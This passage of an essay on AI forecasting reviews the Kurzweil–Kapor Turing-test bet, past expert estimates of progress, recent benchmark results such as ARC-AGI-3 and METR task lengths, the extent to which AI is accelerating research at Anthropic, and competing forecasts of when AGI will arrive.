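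In June 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Business Insider India's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not claim the money.

The results for GPT-4.5 do not settle the bet either. Under the rules given by Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can decide it. Jones and Bergen gave their participants five minutes. When they later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, the models could still pass, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Kapor's judges will have eight times as long, and Kurzweil said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* that he did not think 15 minutes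 was enough. The untimed experiment by Temtsin and colleagues also gives some reason to think extra time helps the judges.

The bet is still open in December 2026, with three years to run. Kurzweil can call for a session before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money for it. Most forecasters expect him to win. His chances were 60% on Manifold in July 2025 and 85% in October 2025 on Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that 525 people had answered.

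### General conversation came early

The fractional-progress forecasts for language were badly wrong. Cardie's estimate implied that human-level performance was 80 years away, in 2093, and it was the most optimistic Hanson collected for any subfield that had not already reached that level. Kautz's estimate implied 180 years, until 2196. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, nine years after Cardie's answer and six after Kautz's.

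At Cardie's pace, language processing would now be about a third of the way to human ability, and at Kautz's pace about 15%. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, measured against a well-educated adult. Language processing includes more than that, so part of the distance may remain, but it is hard to see how two-thirds of it could. Kautz deserves some credit for noticing the acceleration, and the mistake was extending his 10% in a straight line.

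Kurzweil did much better. Judged by general conversation, his date was about seven years too late, but it may prove exactly right for the Turing test under the rules of the bet. Kapor, who doubted that a machine would succeed in his lifetime, has so far been wrong about general conversation, though he could still win the bet.

If a forecaster gets the date right for the wrong reason, there is less cause to trust the next forecast. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes Kurzweil as expecting researchers to reverse-engineer the brain first and then build a machine that could pass as human. But the developers of GPT-3 built it without a detailed model of the brain.

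But Kurzweil was right about two other things. Language models depended on the growth in computing power that he was extrapolating, and they got most of their knowledge from text, much as Kapor said Kurzweil expected. Kapor's objection was sensible, but he seems to have underestimated how much of everyday experience people write down. Computers without bodies can now discuss food and embarrassment well enough to get through a short conversation. The bet will test whether they can do it for two hours with a judge trying to catch them out.

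### AGI forecasts are not yet due

Nobody can tell yet whether these AGI forecasts are right. Hanson's "at least a century" runs to 2112 or later, and AI Impacts' extrapolations range from 2044 to 2392. GPT-5's score of 57% is consistent with all of them. Many current forecasts give far earlier dates for AGI, but they can't refute these because they are also only forecasts. The failed forecast for language is better evidence against Hanson's dates, because it came from the same method and group of experts, and language is one of the few subfields with a clear result to compare.

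Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is harder to judge because it is a probability. If AGI arrives in 2030, that would count against his estimate but wouldn't show that it was unreasonable, since events with an 8% chance do happen.

Kurzweil's date for AGI is also 2029, because he treats passing the Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence. Winning the bet would not prove him right about that, because a machine could pass as human for two hours and still be unable to learn a job. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

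Several of Hanson's answers may never be scorable, because nobody said what "human level" meant in those subfields. Mitchell's 5% for analogical reasoning could refer to solving intelligence-test puzzles or to noticing, as a good scientist does, that two unrelated problems share a structure. In computer-assisted training, the standard might be a human tutor, an average classroom or a good textbook. The 2016 survey was a little more precise, since it specified human-level performance at the tasks researchers in the area studied, but respondents still had to decide which tasks those were.

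The answers about constraint satisfaction illustrate the problem. Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a school timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once. Faltings and Kautz both said that computers had reached or passed human level at this twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had covered 10% of the distance and was slowing down. She may have included turning a headteacher's vague complaints into rules, which is much harder for a machine than searching for a timetable. Nobody recorded which tasks she had in mind, so we cannot tell whether the three experts disagreed.

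## How much work remains between today's systems and AGI?

In 2011, someone who wanted to build AGI could start from Watson or from scratch. In December 2026, they can start from a general model such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which can talk about opera, write software and plan an experiment without being redesigned for each task. These models aren't AGI, because people can still do a lot of intellectual work that the models can't. But the gap is harder to see than Watson's was, because a general model will attempt almost anything and do some of it badly.

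### Paid work as a measure of breadth

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% about a year later, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

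This is a large improvement, but a freelancer who met the standard on only two projects in five would soon lose their clients. The best score rose by 38.8 points in 13 months, and at the same pace the remaining 58.7 points would take about 20 months, until the middle of 2028. This forecast uses the formula behind Hanson's and has the same weakness, which is that it assumes a steady pace. More than half of the gain came between Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2. The remaining projects may also be the hardest.

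Even a perfect score on freelance projects would not amount to AGI. Each project has a brief and a delivery date, so it doesn't require the months an employee may spend learning how one company works.

### Where specialised systems still help

General models produced some of the most important mathematics of 2026. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for fluid flow. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the organisers of ARC Prize think these proofs draw on the same abilities as their own tests, including planning, memory and exploration.

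Specialised systems are still better at forecasting hurricanes. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In protein design, general and specialised models work together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to their targets, but specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

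Such examples add little to the work that remains before AGI. Human meteorologists also rely on specialised models to forecast a hurricane's path, and a general system that could run those models and interpret the results as well as they do would match them.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, measures something closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. It puts a system into a simple game without explaining the rules or the goal. People can complete all the games, but AI systems scored close to zero in the first months after the test launched in March 2026. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a system correctly identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

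Within the year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% under more favorable ones. ARC Prize had also counted the actions that about 500 members of the public needed. In one run under the more favorable conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were and what each control did.

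The two conditions differ mainly in memory. Under the standard condition, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Under the other, software from the model's developer also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect for GPT-5.6. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with the two settings turned on. So part of the apparent inability to learn came from software that discarded the model's reasoning.

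By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with its developer's software and 70.3% under standard conditions, according to Faisal. Fable 5.2 had the highest score under standard conditions at the time, 81.2%.

ARC Prize does not call any of this AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The organisation plans to launch its next test, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. The results also don't account for cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts.

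Another reason for caution is that narrow systems can do fairly well on puzzles of this sort. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, one network with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network and takes 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Neither is close to being a general system, so a high score is better evidence of general ability when the system was not built for the test.

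### The case for more of the same

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If the remaining progress toward AGI follows this pattern, it will take more of the same kind of work.

The best evidence for this view is the steadiness of past improvement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that task length has recently doubled about every four months.

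Algorithms have improved quickly too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, or about 216-fold over three years. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations today would match one of about 2 × 10^28 operations using the methods of three years ago.

Even the systems that compete for ARC Prize's awards improve through many small steps. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built one from a free model with 176 billion parameters. To run it on the contest's limited hardware, Frieder removed some of the model's components and stored others at three bits per number. Several copies of the model work separately on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, writing and testing small programs, and another checks and revises their answers. On the public leaderboards,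 the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder concluded that no single component was responsible for these scores and used the phrase "no silver bullet", as Ferrucci had for Watson.

However, the comparison with Watson is a little misleading because Frieder started with a model that could already write programs and form hypotheses. The small steps turned that model into a good puzzle solver but did not produce those abilities.

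There are also reasons to doubt that the trend in task length leads to AGI. METR usually measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, that was at least 16 hours, but it fell to 3 hours and 6 minutes when METR required 80% success, and many jobs require 99.9% or more. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows how long the tasks would have to be before a company could do without its human programmers. It is unclear whether any finite length would be enough.

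### What might be missing

The ability to keep learning is the most obvious candidate for what today's systems still lack. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for it, and Sutton expects the successors of language models to have it.

For now, developers work around the problem by letting models take notes. Frieder's agents write down confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts as they play, and reread them later. The underlying model doesn't change during a game. This evidently works for a puzzle, but it may not work as well for a job. Suppose an employee reads and hears 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens. A model that can consider a million tokens at once would reach its limit after 25 days. It would then have to rely on summaries, or search its old records much as Watson searched an encyclopedia. Faisal reports that a method of the second kind, in which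 a model uses code to search its complete history, won first place among the papers submitted to ARC Prize in 2026.

A good system for storing and retrieving notes may be enough. But most of what makes an experienced doctor better than a new one is not in their notes, and it is unclear how much of that kind of expertise a model could write down for itself.

People also learn from far less data than language models do. At 30,000 words a day, a person takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. GPT-3 was trained on about 1,000 times as much text, and Qwen2.5-14B on about 60,000 times as much. Case and Danger argue that symbolic methods, which search for short programs that explain the data, could help close this gap. Their program combined with the previous year's best neural system scored 31.53% on ARC-AGI-2. That was some evidence that the two approaches complement each other, but Frieder's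 system, which was built around a language model, scored far higher in the same year.

The word counts may also exaggerate the problem, because training a model covers some of what evolution did for people as well as what they learn in their lives. Once trained, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to work out a new game. For the work that remains, the amount of experience a model needs for each further task matters more than the amount of text used in its initial training.

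The last candidate is judgement about what is worth doing. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, and says this ability might not come from more computation and data. In that case progress would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer. The company thinks this is unlikely, partly because Claude's judgement has been improving. Its researchers took 129 moments when a person had led a research session in an unhelpful direction, and had models propose the next step instead. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session turned out, preferred the model's proposal 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. But the researchers chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than human researchers.

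Of these three, continual learning seems the most likely to need different methods. The other two have at least been improving under present methods, while the usual remedy for the lack of continual learning is to work around it.

### Training one skill at a time

Developers now train models extensively through reinforcement learning. Each kind of task needs a training environment, which consists of problems to solve and a way to grade the results. This looks similar to how IBM trained Watson for medicine. If every skill needs its own environment, today's developers may be repeating IBM's approach with a bigger budget.

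Whether that is so depends on how much practice at one skill improves another, which is called transfer. In Anthropic's comparison table, its newest generation of models did better than the previous one on all 14 benchmarks. In a simulated test of robot control, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Transfer could explain such broad improvement, but Anthropic may have trained the new models on more of everything, which would have improved them everywhere without any transfer.

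The same table contains some evidence that skills don't all improve together. GPT-6 Astra scored about nine points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of scientific work with a computer, but about ten points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. If practice at one skill carried over perfectly to others, the same model would have scored higher on both. The differences presumably reflect what each company chose to train on.

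Results on unfamiliar tasks are more informative, since nobody can have built an environment for a task they haven't seen. GPT-3's tuning carried over to questions about computer code. Success at ARC-AGI-3's hidden games is a more recent example, though a weaker one than it looks, because some of the games are public and a developer can imitate them. Still, a model that has practised on a hundred games and then learns the next from a few dozen actions has acquired something general, at least about games.

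The present approach repeats part of Watson's pattern, but each new task takes much less work. Suppose, as a worst case, that 10,000 skills each need a separate environment and nothing learned for one skill helps with another. At one person-month per environment, building them all would take about 830 person-years, or 8 to 14 times the work of Watson's core team. At $250,000 per person-year, that would cost about $210 million, less than half of what GPT-4.5's training run may have cost.

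This estimate could be far too low for two reasons. First, some skills are very hard to grade, such as bringing up a child or running a company for ten years, and a month would not be nearly enough for these. Second, 10,000 may be too low. Much office work depends on knowing the particular office, its customers and its odd old software, and there are millions of offices. Nobody can build an environment for each, so a general system would have to learn these things after it arrived, which again raises the problem of continual learning.

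### When models do the work

Person-years are becoming a poor measure of the remaining work, because people no longer do all of it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software as of May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The job can be counted as four person-years or as only the hours that the engineer spent on it. Anthropic's effort is growing very fast if Claude's work is counted as the time a person would have needed, but only as fast as the company hires if only human hours count. A 2011 prediction that AGI would take 100,000 person-years could be right by the first measure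 and far off by the second.

Lines of code are an unreliable guide to progress, as Anthropic itself says. If coding took half of an engineer's time and AI made it instantaneous, the engineer could get only twice as much done, unless the rest of the job also went faster. In March, the median estimate among 130 of the company's research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, warned that its sample was small and that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Campbell (2026) reported in September that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

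Better evidence came in November, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal results, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

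The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than twice the labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on its training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms, and AI researchers mainly speed up progress on algorithms. Suppose that 40% of normal progress came from more computation and 60% from better algorithms. To double the total while computation grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to rise from 60% to 160% of the old total, which is 2.7 times as fast.

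Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two matter equally and the rate of progress depends on the square root of each. Making progress 2.7 times as fast with the same amount of computation therefore takes about seven times as much labour (2.7^2). Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times for today because researchers use up the easy ideas first, but she calls that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

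Cotra adds that this is more like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside than like hiring ten times as many people. A team of ten doesn't do ten times the work of one person, because its members have to coordinate and wait for each other. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

AI could greatly shorten the calendar time by speeding up the work. Suppose ten years of work remain at the old pace. If the pace doubles every year, the first three years cover seven years of work, and the rest takes less than five months. But if five of the ten years are work that AI can't speed up, such as building power stations and chip factories, the total can't fall below five years. Anthropic lists chip production and the electricity supply among the things that could slow progress. Lorica notes that METR found no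 obvious bottleneck within the next year.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that advanced AI would arrive much sooner than the group had expected in August. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached roughly when a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The second, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

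The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a very different picture. It covers AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), and defines AGI by comparison with professionals who outperform 90% of their colleagues.

| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
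| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
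| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The 2050 in the table is the experts' median date for a 50% chance of AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Their median date for a 75% chance, on the same assumption, is 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the date for even odds is closer to 2058. The survey also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which might be some time after it first existed.

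These definitions don't explain the disagreement. Top experts are harder to beat than people at the 90th percentile, so the earlier forecast is for the harder target. A company's decision to keep such a system to itself, or its inability to sell it affordably, could hardly account for a gap of decades between the forecasts.

The dates in the November forecast come from several methods, whose results range from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extends a trend in the quality of AI's research judgement, and another extends a trend in how much of Anthropic's work is automated. Their rough agreement is less impressive than it seems, because they rely heavily on evidence from one company. If METR's estimate is wrong, or Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks doesn't extend to messier ones, most of the methods will be wrong.

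The group's forecasts have also been too early before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast for 2025 were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In 2026, their forecasts were too slow instead. They now take METR's report to imply that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, but in August even their most aggressive model gave this less than a 4% chance.

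Progress has similarly surprised the panel. When its members answered the survey, the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80% success took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress they had expected in eight months came in less than three weeks. Many of them would probably give earlier dates now, but moving from 2050 to 2027 would take a very large change of mind.
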